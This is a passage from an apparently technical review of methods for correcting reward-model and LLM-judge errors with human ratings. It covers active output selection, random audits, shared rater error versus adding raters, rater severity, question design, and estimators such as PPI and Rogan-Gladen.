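NAOD's regret was 29% lower than the unadjusted rule's and 59% lower than random selection's. It beat the unadjusted rule in 14 of the 15 splits and at every budget, though its advantage narrowed as the number of judge labels grew. The entropy rule, which is based only on uncertainty about outcomes, left the model worse than it was before any new labels.

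The practical benefit is less clear. Choosing comparisons with NAOD instead of at random improved accuracy in predicting human choices by only 0.05 percentage points, and NAOD's large advantage in regret is relative to another fitted model. The experiment also used 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, at least 16 times the number of new human labels. A developer with only a few dozen trusted verdicts could not learn the judge's deviations this way.

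### Optimal design and Laplace-based querying

The D-optimal rule had already done well in simulations. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extended it from single outputs to lists of answers that a person rates or ranks together. The design does not depend on the responses, so a developer can compute it before collecting any. The researchers compared it with uniform sampling, two simpler designs based on the average features of each list, and APO, which greedily reduces the largest error in ranking pairs.

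On 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, with five answers each, Mukherjee and colleagues' method needed 150 rankings to match the best result any other method reached with 500. On 2,000 questions from an Anthropic dataset, with two answers each, it needed 300 comparisons to match the others' best result with 1,000. However, they simulated the human responses from the same kind of linear model that they then fitted, so the tests do not show how the method performs when the reward model is misspecified.

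Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, measure uncertainty in a neural reward model instead. They apply the Laplace approximation to only the last layer, about 512 parameters, which gives each answer's score a mean and a variance. The method draws a plausible score for each answer, takes the answer with the highest score, and pairs it with a rival. One rule picks the rival whose predicted probability of winning has the largest variance. The other favours strong rivals, and a setting α mixes the two rules.

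They tested the method on a language model with 70 million parameters, using another reward model in place of human annotators. After 1,400 comparisons, the best mixture predicted 59.7% of held-out preferences, against 56.1% for randomly chosen pairs, averaged over three runs. In a single run with 3,500 comparisons, the best mixture reached 63.5% and random pairs 54.9%. The best setting in that run gave no weight to the variance and favoured strong rivals, while the pure variance rule reached 58.7%. The gains therefore do not come from uncertainty alone, but one run is weak evidence for a difference of this size.

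A last-layer approximation also has the limitation shown in the straight-line example. If the earlier layers represent an accurate answer and a subtly false one almost identically, modelling uncertainty about the last layer will not distinguish them.

The benefit of active selection also depends on how uncertainty is estimated. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active selection clearly beat random selection when the uncertainty came from an ensemble of networks or the Laplace approximation, but not when it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The paper's own method did about as well with random queries as with active ones.

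### Looking for disagreement with the policy

Conflict-aware sampling looks for confident mistakes directly, by comparing the reward model with the language model it will train. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, sample several answers to a prompt and calculate, for each answer,

conflict = |(reward − mean reward)/s_r − (log-probability − mean log-probability)/s_p|.

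The means and the standard deviations s_r and s_p are calculated from the answers to that prompt. If an answer's reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 1 below, its conflict is 2.5. The method sends a prompt's answers for feedback if their average conflict exceeds a threshold and the two models rank them differently.

The rule doesn't use an uncertainty estimate, so it can catch wrong scores even when the reward model's estimated uncertainty is low. It will miss errors that both models share, such as a bias toward confident prose. It may also flag good answers just because they are long, since each extra word lowers the log-probability of the whole answer.

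To test it, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues trained a language model and a smaller reward model on different, slightly overlapping sets of harm categories. A stronger reward model or GPT-4o supplied the feedback in place of people. The three baselines were training with the original reward model, RSO (a method that filters answers by that model's scores), and feedback on an equal number of random answers. The table gives the results with feedback from the stronger reward model at the strictest threshold. Lower safety scores and higher helpfulness scores are better.

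| Method | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| RSO | 2.84 | −1.02 |
| Feedback on random answers | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Feedback on high-conflict answers | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Feedback from GPT-4o gave a similar pattern. Stricter thresholds improved safety even though they selected fewer answers. Better targeting, which Liu, Khajavi and colleagues credit for this, can't be the only cause, because the random baseline also improved with the same falling number of answers, from 2.27 at the loosest threshold to −0.64 at the strictest. The fairer measure of targeting is the gap between the two methods at the same threshold, which for safety was about 0.7 at the two looser settings and 2.3 at the strictest.

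### The case for random sampling

Random sampling chooses outputs without a model, so a faulty model cannot skew the choice, and in several experiments it was hard to improve on. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The alternative was an active rule that first selected the prompts on which the model's answers varied most, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, this rule brought little or no consistent gain in win rate over random sampling and took about 20 times as long per round. The paper suggests that answers from the current model are already varied and relevant enough for random choice to work well.

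Active selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When Oh and colleagues trained the model Gemma-2B to be harmless, its scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 percentage points with random sampling, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With the active rule, the average drop was less than half a point. They tested only one active rule, and language models supplied the labels. The extra computing time for active selection matters less when experts supply the labels.

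A poor selection rule can also do worse than random choice. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that this happened with rules designed to identify the best answers. The rules identified good answers but paired them with each other, and the differences were too small to learn from. Rules designed to pick pairs with a clear difference in quality produced better training data.

Another advantage of sampling outputs at random from the current policy is that the average residual is an unbiased estimate of the reward model's average gap to the raters. The average over actively selected outputs is biased because the acquisition rule selects unusual ones. Reweighting can correct this only if every output had a known, non-zero chance of selection, and a rule that always takes the top candidate gives most outputs no chance.

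A developer can combine active selection with a random audit. With 500 ratings, they might select 400 outputs actively and draw 100 at random. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 2.2, the audit measures the average gap to within about 0.4 points. It also tests the Gaussian process. If the model is correct, about five of the 100 audit ratings should fall outside its 95% prediction ranges. If twelve do, the kernel or the noise variance is probably wrong. The developer has to keep the audit ratings out of the fit until this check is complete.

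An audit of this size can easily miss rare failures. If the reward model badly overrates 1% of outputs, a hundred random draws will miss all of them 37% of the time, so the developer still needs actively selected ratings to help find them. Stratified sampling helps when the developer knows where to look for failures. If legal questions make up 2% of traffic, a random audit of a hundred has a 13% chance of containing none. The developer can draw ten legal questions and ninety others at random, then give the legal average a weight of 2% in the overall estimate.

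Ordinary ratings include the raters' shared error, so to estimate the average of δ, the developer also needs trusted verdicts on a random subset of the audited outputs. These outputs also serve as anchor items.

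## Is it better to improve the questions or to add raters?

Once a developer has chosen which outputs to rate, they can make the ratings more accurate by paying more people to rate each output or by improving the elicitation design, for example by rewording the question or giving raters more information. Adding raters reduces the error from random differences between people, while a better design can reduce the errors that all raters share. The better choice depends on which kind of error is larger.

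### How far averaging helps

Suppose m different people rate output x. The average of their ratings is

ȳ = r*(x) + b(x) + (1/m) Σ (u_j + ε_j).

Subtracting the target reward leaves the shared error b(x) and the mean of m independent terms. Let τ_b² be the variance of the shared error across outputs, and σ² the combined variance of severity and noise in one person's rating. A mean of m independent terms has a variance of σ²/m, and the variances of independent errors add up, so the average rating has an error variance of

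τ_b² + σ²/m.

The table uses τ_b² = 0.25 and σ² = 1 for the original question. The new question halves the size of the shared error, which reduces its variance to 0.0625.

| Raters per output | Error variance, original question | Error variance, new question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Three raters answering the new question are as accurate as seven answering the original. Six raters answering the new question have an error variance of 0.23, lower than any number of raters could reach with the original. Even an unlimited number of raters answering the original question would be only as accurate as five raters whose errors were independent.

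Extra raters help most when there are few. A fourth rater reduces the error variance by 0.083, but an eleventh reduces it by only 0.009. Redesigning the question to make the shared error 10% smaller reduces the variance by 0.048, however many raters there are. If both cost the same, adding a rater is the better choice for a developer with three raters per output, but improving the question is better for one with ten. If τ_b² were only 0.01, though, even a question that eliminated the shared error would reduce the variance by only 0.01.

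A redesign can also add noise. Asking raters to look up every factual claim might remove a shared error about facts, but raters differ in how well they search. If this raised σ² to 1.5, the error variance with three raters would be 0.56, hardly better than the 0.58 for the original question. With ten raters it would be 0.21, compared with 0.35 for the original, so a noisier question can still be worth using if there are enough raters.

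### Ten raters on one output

The formula covers a single output, but a Gaussian process also uses each rating to estimate the reward model's error on similar outputs. The earlier example had one rating, a prior variance and length-scale of 1, and a noise variance of 0.25. If ten people rate the same output, the noise variance of their average rating is 0.025.

| Distance from the rated answer | Standard deviation, one rater | Standard deviation, ten raters |
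|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nine more ratings of one answer greatly improve the estimate for that answer but do almost nothing for the others. If the ten people instead rated ten widely separated answers, the standard deviation would be 0.45 for each, and the average variance over the ten answers would be 0.20, compared with 0.90 if everyone rated the same one. With a noise variance of 4, spreading the ratings out still gives a lower average variance, but the difference is smaller (0.80 compared with 0.93). The first rating of an answer always removes more uncertainty than the second, so repeats are inefficient when all answers matter equally. A developer still needs some repeats to estimate the noise.

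These standard deviations are correct only if raters share no error. Suppose b has a variance of 0.25 and the developer leaves it out of the model. With one rater, the calculated standard deviation at the rated answer is 0.45, but the typical error in δ is 0.60. With ten raters, the calculated figure falls to 0.16 but the typical error falls only to 0.51, so the extra raters increase the developer's confidence much more than the accuracy of the estimate.

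### When most raters make the same mistake

Measuring shared error requires a task with known answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports, for which experts had already established the right answers. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly suggested by an AI. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted several kinds of mistake in them.

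Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the task's reporting rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The table shows how often a majority vote would catch each kind of mistake if each person independently had the same chance of noticing it.

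| Kind of mistake | One person | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling or swapped digits | 82% | 91% | 99% |
| Figure that breaks the rules | 31% | 23% | 9% |

Adding raters makes the verdict worse when most people are wrong, because a larger group reproduces the majority's view more reliably. Clearer rules or worked examples might have raised the 31%, but Beck and colleagues did not test this.

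The errors also depended on who the raters were. Beck and colleagues had surveyed some participants a week earlier about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with a favourable view overlooked more mistakes, while sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. More than half of the participants had not taken the survey, and their accuracy resembled that of the people who favoured AI. A developer who recruits in the usual way may therefore get raters who accept AI output too readily, and recruiting more people from the same source would not change that.

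### Harsh raters and small panels

Experts also differ systematically. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages on eight criteria, using shared instructions. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters always agree and about 0 if two ratings of the same response are no more alike than ratings of different responses. The coefficient ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers typically consider the minimum acceptable.

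Much of this disagreement came from some psychiatrists consistently giving higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where safety matters most, and least about those on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

A difference in severity averages out only if the raters change from output to output. If one member of a three-person panel always scores 1.5 points below the other two, this lowers the panel's average by half a point on every output. A constant shift does not affect the ranking of answers, but severity can distort the ranking when raters specialise. If the harsh rater scores all the medical answers and a lenient one scores the legal answers, the Gaussian process will estimate that the reward model overrates medical answers.

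A standard remedy in educational testing is the many-facet Rasch model, which extends work that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It estimates each rater's severity along with each output's quality:

log [P(mark c) / P(mark c − 1)] = quality − severity − threshold for c.

Suppose an answer's quality is 1 above the threshold between a 3 and a 4. When choosing between those two marks, a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 has an 82% chance of giving the 4, and a harsh rater with a severity of 0.5 has a 62% chance. To separate severity from quality, the developer has to have raters score some of the same outputs. The basic model also assumes that a harsh rater is equally harsh on everything, so it would poorly describe a psychiatrist who is strict only when rating answers about suicide.

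Neither the Rasch model nor the intraclass correlation can detect an error that all raters make. Shared error tends to raise agreement. If every rater overrates long answers, their scores rise and fall together, and the intraclass correlation goes up. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, describes bias shared by the people and the model as a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations. To estimate τ_b², a developer needs trusted verdicts on some outputs, the anchor items described earlier.

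### Changing what raters are asked

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer can bring people's choices closer to what reward-learning software assumes. Participants compared short paths of a vehicle on a grid, where each move loses a point, coins earn points and reaching the goal earns many more. RLHF software usually assumes that people prefer the path with the higher total reward. People may instead judge paths by regret, or how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best available ones.

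These assumptions can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a vehicle gains one point for each coin and loses one for each move. A vehicle that collects two coins in three moves while driving away from the goal scores −1, and one that drives three squares straight towards the goal scores −3. The first has the higher total, even though the second made better decisions. If the software treats people's choices as comparisons of totals when people are actually judging decisions, it will misinterpret this choice however many people make it.

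The researchers knew the target reward because they had taught all participants the scoring rules, so they could check whether a reward learned from participants' choices led to near-optimal behaviour. They tried three interventions: showing each path's total reward or regret, training people to calculate it, and rewording the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The total-reward version asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and the regret version asked which path reflected better decision-making.

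| Intervention | Intended standard | People per group | Choices moved towards it? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Total reward | 39 to 42 | Yes | Better |
| Displaying the number | Regret | 42 to 43 | Yes | Better |
| Training | Total reward | 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Total reward | 10 | Yes | Better |
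| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 | No | Better |
| Rewording | Total reward | 9 | Yes, slightly | Better |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Better |

Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Training had large effects on the original task, but learning to calculate regret and then a new task may have tired participants. They reported more difficulty concentrating than participants who had learned to calculate the simpler total.

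Rewording is the cheapest intervention, and it had the weakest effects. In a further experiment, where the grid contained tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, neither reworded question moved choices significantly towards its intended standard. One, which asked people which path they would prefer to start with, moved choices significantly towards regret instead. Developers therefore have to test a new wording, because even a plausible one may do nothing or move choices towards the wrong standard.

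The groups were small, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the learned rewards by their curves, without significance tests. They point out that the difference between these standards largely disappears when people judge a single chatbot answer, because the answer counts as one step. The experiments are good evidence that an interface can change people's choices, but they don't identify a better question for rating chatbots.

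More data sometimes made up for a weaker design. Displaying total reward led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control did at every training set size except the largest, where the two did equally well. The display therefore seems to have reduced the number of labels needed rather than removed a lasting error, though near-optimal behaviour is a coarse measure and might not reveal a small error.

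### What raters know and how much work they do

Raters' beliefs about an AI system can also affect their choices. A fast route along a cliff suits a skilled driver but not a clumsy one, so a rater who overestimates a self-driving car's skill may encourage it to take dangerous routes. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, another a video of it crashing, and a third no video. Everyone then chose between pairs of clips in which the car drove either faster or more cautiously.

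People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The experiment shows that information about the system can influence ratings, but it did not test whether it made the ratings more accurate.

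In a simulation with artificial raters, Dandekar and colleagues found that raters usually produced better results when they had correct beliefs about how often the agent moved at random. When it did so 30% or 50% of the time, raters with correct beliefs did best. At 10%, however, they produced an average return of 1.47, compared with 3.11 for raters who assumed a perfect agent.

Beck and colleagues varied three parts of their checking task and found little overall improvement from any of them. When people had to type in the right figure after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more mistakes but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. In a simple comparison, accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, but the regression analysis found no difference.

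A change like this can still matter for a reward model. If raters have to justify low scores but not high ones, they may score flawed answers higher to save effort. The percentage of correct judgements could stay the same while the errors shift towards leniency, which would add to the shared error on bad answers.

The other two changes had no clear effect. One made the first three suggestions all right or all wrong, which hardly affected how people judged the remaining seven. The other offered a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been trying hard, or that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. If ability rather than effort limits accuracy, paying the same people more will not reduce their shared error.

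### Mixing ratings and comparisons

The choice of scale is also part of the design. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) study how to combine thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings with comparisons to find the best few items in a large pool on a fixed budget. A few ratings roughly separate the good items from the bad, and then comparisons can rank the leading candidates. Starting with comparisons would waste many of them on pairs of poor items.

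Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm chooses the next question by how much it should reduce serious selection mistakes, relative to the cost of asking. Ratings also provide information about the average quality of the whole pool, which reduces uncertainty about every item without helping to rank them. A rule that rewarded any reduction in uncertainty would therefore favour ratings too much, so the algorithm corrects for this. In simulations, it did better than the few existing methods, but Goldberger and Rudi present no results from real raters.

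Ratings from the same person can have some of the advantages of comparisons. If severity and noise each have a variance of 1, the difference between two answers' ratings has an error variance of 4 when a different person rates each answer and 2 when one person rates both. So having one person rate both is as useful for learning which answer is better as doubling the number of raters. But the first answer may influence how the person scores the second.

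### The case for more raters

More raters are especially valuable when the goal is to model the opinions of a varied population. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models that adapt to individual users, including people who supplied no training data. The paper examines how much a model's average loss on its training comparisons can differ from its average loss across the whole population, where loss measures how badly the model predicts a choice, from 0 to 1.

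With J raters who each judge n pairs, the difference is at most

(1/3J) · [g + √(g² + 18gJ(W/n + V))].

W is the average variance of the loss for a single person, V is the variance between people's average losses, and g is ln(2/p), where p is the probability that the bound fails. More examples per person reduce only the term W/n. The contribution of V shrinks only as J increases, so for a fixed total of nJ comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a separate draw of a person.

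For example, let W be 0.04, V be 0.01 and p be 5%, and suppose the developer can afford 1,000 comparisons.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Upper bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02 |

Even unlimited comparisons from the same ten people would leave the bound at 0.27. These figures are upper limits rather than expected errors, but they are a good reason not to rely on a small panel. In experiments with language models, Barreto and colleagues found that their adaptive model helped more when there were more raters and when the raters' preferences were more diverse.

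The recommendation is to increase the total number of raters, not the number who judge each output. Having a thousand people each judge a different pair meets this recommendation and also gives the broad coverage that a Gaussian process needs. The bound has no term for errors that raters share, because the target is the preferences of the population the raters come from.

### More raters or more items?

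In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how many items and how many responses per item are needed to compare two AI models reliably when people disagree about the right labels. They analysed datasets with several human labels per item and ran simulations based on them, varying both numbers. For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models gave reliable results with 1,000 labels or fewer in total. The smallest sufficient set of labels almost always had more than ten responses per item.

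The best balance between items and raters depended on how the researchers scored the models. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that more items are generally better for checking whether a model matches the majority's label, while more raters per item are better for checking whether it reproduces the whole range of opinion. A majority label is the same whether 51% or 95% of people support it, so measuring how many people support it requires many opinions on the same item.

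The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treated responses to different items as independent, but real raters usually label many items. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), kept track of who gave each label. The table shows the smallest budget tested that was enough to distinguish a good model from one with 30% of its responses altered. The first dataset contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and the second toxicity ratings of social media comments.

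| Dataset and score | Labels needed, raters not tracked | Labels needed, raters tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety, majority label | 5,000 (40 per item) | 5,000 (40 per item) |
| Chatbot safety, range of opinion | 1,000 (40 per item) | 1,000 (100 per item) |
| Toxicity, majority label | 500 (1 per item) | 2,500 (1 per item) |
| Toxicity, range of opinion | 500 (9 per item) | 1,000 (20 per item) |

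Tracking which rater gave each label increased the number of labels needed on the toxicity data, because a rater's habits affect every item they label. Where the budget stayed the same, the results were less statistically certain. The chatbot data in the table are an exception to Korn and Welty's rule, because they needed 40 raters per item even for the majority label.

Other evidence is mixed. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about comparisons, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones if the budget is large enough. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) mentions a medical-image dataset where accuracy stopped improving after about six non-specialist raters per image region. Errors shared between raters would produce such a plateau, but it isn't proof of them, because each new rater also adds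 less when errors are independent.

These studies measure how precisely a sample represents the raters' opinions. In the Google and Rochester simulations, the pool of raters supplies the correct labels, so a mistake shared by the whole pool counts as correct. The studies also address the comparison of two finished models, which requires one reliable overall score. Fitting a discrepancy term to correct a reward model requires finding where the model is wrong, which usually favours rating more outputs.

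### Disagreement without error

The readers who disagree about jokes in a tax answer have different preferences and are not making mistakes. The same is true of the users in an example from Barreto and colleagues, where 51% prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer another. Adding raters would give a more precise estimate of that split, but improving the question should not change it.

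Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists in their study and concluded that much of the disagreement came from different clinical approaches. Some psychiatrists emphasized safety, while others emphasized keeping the person engaged or cultural context. A chatbot trained on their average scores might learn a compromise that no psychiatrist would recommend.

Jafari and colleagues argue that a larger pool of raters could not resolve the disagreement. More raters could not establish which approach is right, but they could show how common each one is, which three psychiatrists cannot. That would help a developer aiming for the average opinion of the profession, but one who has decided to put safety first needs psychiatrists who apply that standard.

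Better design can help distinguish differences of opinion from mistakes. If a rater changes a score after seeing evidence that an answer is false, the original score was probably a mistake. If raters who disagree give the same scores a month later and can explain them, they more likely differ in values. But a design can also hide legitimate disagreement. Instructions to put safety first would make the psychiatrists agree more closely by settling the dispute in advance.

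When raters disagree more about some outputs than others, a developer can also vary the number of raters per output. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more people to items that are likely to divide opinion and fewer to those with a strong consensus. Its models predicted the amount of disagreement moderately well from the items alone. However, they often underestimated disagreement on the items with the most opposed opinions, so this method would assign too few raters to some of the items that need them most.

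### Comparing the two at equal cost

None of these studies compares a better question with more raters at equal cost. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the question and the amount of training data, but not the number of raters per pair. The Google and Rochester researchers changed the number of raters but not the questions. In the first table, the advantage of a better question therefore comes from the formula and the assumed variances, and a real redesign might not halve the shared error.

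Redesigning the question is worthwhile if it costs less than the ratings it saves. With the variances in that table, rating 500 outputs takes 3,500 ratings on the original question (seven people per output) and 1,500 on the new one (three per output), a saving of 2,000. With only 50 outputs, the redesign would save 200 ratings, which might not cover the cost of writing and testing a new question. If the new question takes more than about 2.3 times as long to answer, its ratings will cost more in total.

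The developer can run a pilot to estimate the shared error before choosing. Suppose ten people rate each of 30 outputs with trusted verdicts, and the average squared gap between the mean rating and the verdict is 0.35. If noise and severity give individual ratings a variance of 1, they contribute 0.10 to this figure after averaging over ten raters. The remaining 0.25 is the estimated shared error, with a standard error of about 0.09. If the average squared gap were 0.11 instead, the estimate would be only 0.01, and the developer would have little reason to change the question.

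Confirming that the new question is better takes a larger experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error variances of 0.58 and 0.40, the developer would need trusted verdicts on about 220 outputs for each version of the question, or fewer if both groups rate the same outputs. A fair test would also give both versions the same total rating time. If the new question takes twice as long, the developer would compare three raters on the new question with six on the original, and the predicted error variances are 0.40 and 0.42. Detecting a difference that small would take about 12,000 trusted verdicts per version.

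## When is a simpler correction enough?

A Gaussian process can model errors that vary from subject to subject, but it needs enough ratings to estimate them. With few ratings, a developer may do better to shift every score by a constant or adjust for a feature such as length. The choice also depends on the purpose, because estimating a chatbot's average score is much easier than correcting the score of each answer.

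### From a constant to a Gaussian process

The simplest correction is to estimate the average residual from a random audit and add it to every score. This helps a developer who reports an average score or blocks answers below a threshold, but it does not change the ranking of answers or affect RLHF training.

A linear correction estimates the discrepancy as

δ(x) ≈ a + c₁z₁(x) + … + c_k z_k(x),

where z₁ to z_k are known features of the output, such as its length or number of headings. It can change the ranking, for example by lowering the scores of long answers. With n ratings, estimating each coefficient adds roughly σ²/n to the average squared error. For 50 ratings with a noise variance of 4, that is 0.08, so a feature is worth including only if it accounts for more than 0.08 of the reward model's squared error.

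Suppose a reward model overrates answers by one point on average. Its error also varies with answer length and between fifty equally common subjects, each of which sources of variation adds a variance of 0.5. Length is unrelated to subject, and the developer spreads the ratings evenly over the subjects. The table gives the average squared error that remains after each correction.

| Correction | 50 ratings | 200 ratings | 2,000 ratings |
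|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Constant | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Linear in length | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear, plus a Gaussian process over subjects | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The last row assumes that the developer knows the right prior and noise variances. With one rating per subject, subject errors are hard to distinguish from noise. If the developer set the prior variance for subjects to 4 instead of 0.5, the error with 50 ratings would be about 1.3, worse than with a constant.

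### Choosing on held-out ratings

To choose between corrections, the developer can fit each one to four fifths of the ratings, measure its squared error on the remaining fifth, and repeat this until each fifth has been held out once. All answers to the same prompt should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise a Gaussian process can look accurate just because its training data contains near-copies of the test answers.

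Rating noise makes this comparison imprecise. With 200 ratings in the example, the Gaussian process beats the linear correction by about 0.16 before rounding, but the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.12. A difference of that size would reach two standard errors only with about 450 test ratings. When the evidence is this weak, the linear correction is a sensible default because it has fewer settings to get wrong.

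Because ordinary ratings include the raters' shared error, the developer has to test on anchor items to find the correction closest to the target.

### Estimating an average

A developer who wants only a system's average score does not need to know where the reward model errs. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference (PPI). The developer scores a large number N of outputs and has people rate a separate random sample of n. The estimate is

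(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ,θ) + (1/n) Σ [yⱼ − f(xⱼ,θ)].

The first sum runs over the scored outputs and the second over the rated ones, so PPI is the constant correction applied to an average. It gives an unbiased estimate of the average rating, however irregular the reward model's errors are, provided the rated outputs are a random sample of the kind being scored. Its variance is the variance of the scores divided by N plus the variance of the residuals divided by n. PPI therefore has lower variance than the average of the ratings alone if N is large and the residuals vary less than the ratings do.

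A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the scores by a number λ, chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the scores.

The Rogan-Gladen correction applies to yes-or-no verdicts. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let P be the share of answers that an automated judge accepts. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it rejects. The estimated share of good answers is

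(P + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For example, suppose people label 200 answers and find 120 good and 80 bad. The judge accepts 108 of the good ones and 24 of the bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. On another 10,000 answers, it accepts 66%. In the labelled sample, the judge accepts 66% and people accept 60%, so PPI subtracts six points from the judge's rate on the 10,000 answers and gives 60%. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, which is also 60%.

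The standard error is 3.5 percentage points for the 200 labels alone, 3.0 for PPI, 2.7 for PPI++ and 4.4 for Rogan-Gladen, so here the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive when the correction helps. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, that accuracy must exceed about 85% before the correction can be more precise than using the same number of human labels directly.

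Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also show that no standard estimator improves on PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts. They estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using two language models as judges and human labels for a random tenth of the comparisons. The 90% confidence intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give a width of about 0.23 to 0.26, so these weak judges seem to have added little or no information.

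A more flexible correction can make an average more precise. In simulations where the true outcome was a curved function of the judge's score, Chen and colleagues got the narrowest intervals by fitting a curve. But PPI's intervals were still valid, so choosing the wrong correction made the average less precise without biasing it.

### When the labelled sample differs

These guarantees depend on how the labelled sample relates to the outputs being judged. The next table keeps the example's 200 labels and λ = 0.63 but changes the 10,000 answers.

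| The 10,000 answers | Truly good | Judge accepts | PPI | PPI++ | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the labelled sample | 60% | 66% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Better, with the same judge error rates | 70% | 72% | 66% | 64% | 70% |
| No better, but the judge accepts half the bad ones | 60% | 74% | 68% | 65% | 73% |

Rogan-Gladen remains correct when only the share of good answers changes, because it relies on the judge's error rates, which stay the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that held the true share at 50% and varied the share in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed, but Rogan-Gladen was not.

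The last row of the table is a more worrying case for reward models. A new system may write fluent but wrong answers that fool the judge more often than the old system's mistakes did. The judge's error rates then change, and Rogan-Gladen gives the worst estimate of the three.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar failure on real data when comparing the accuracy of two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro benchmark questions. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table shows the estimated difference for each of two judges.

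| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one labelled set for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, a labelled set for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, a labelled set for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

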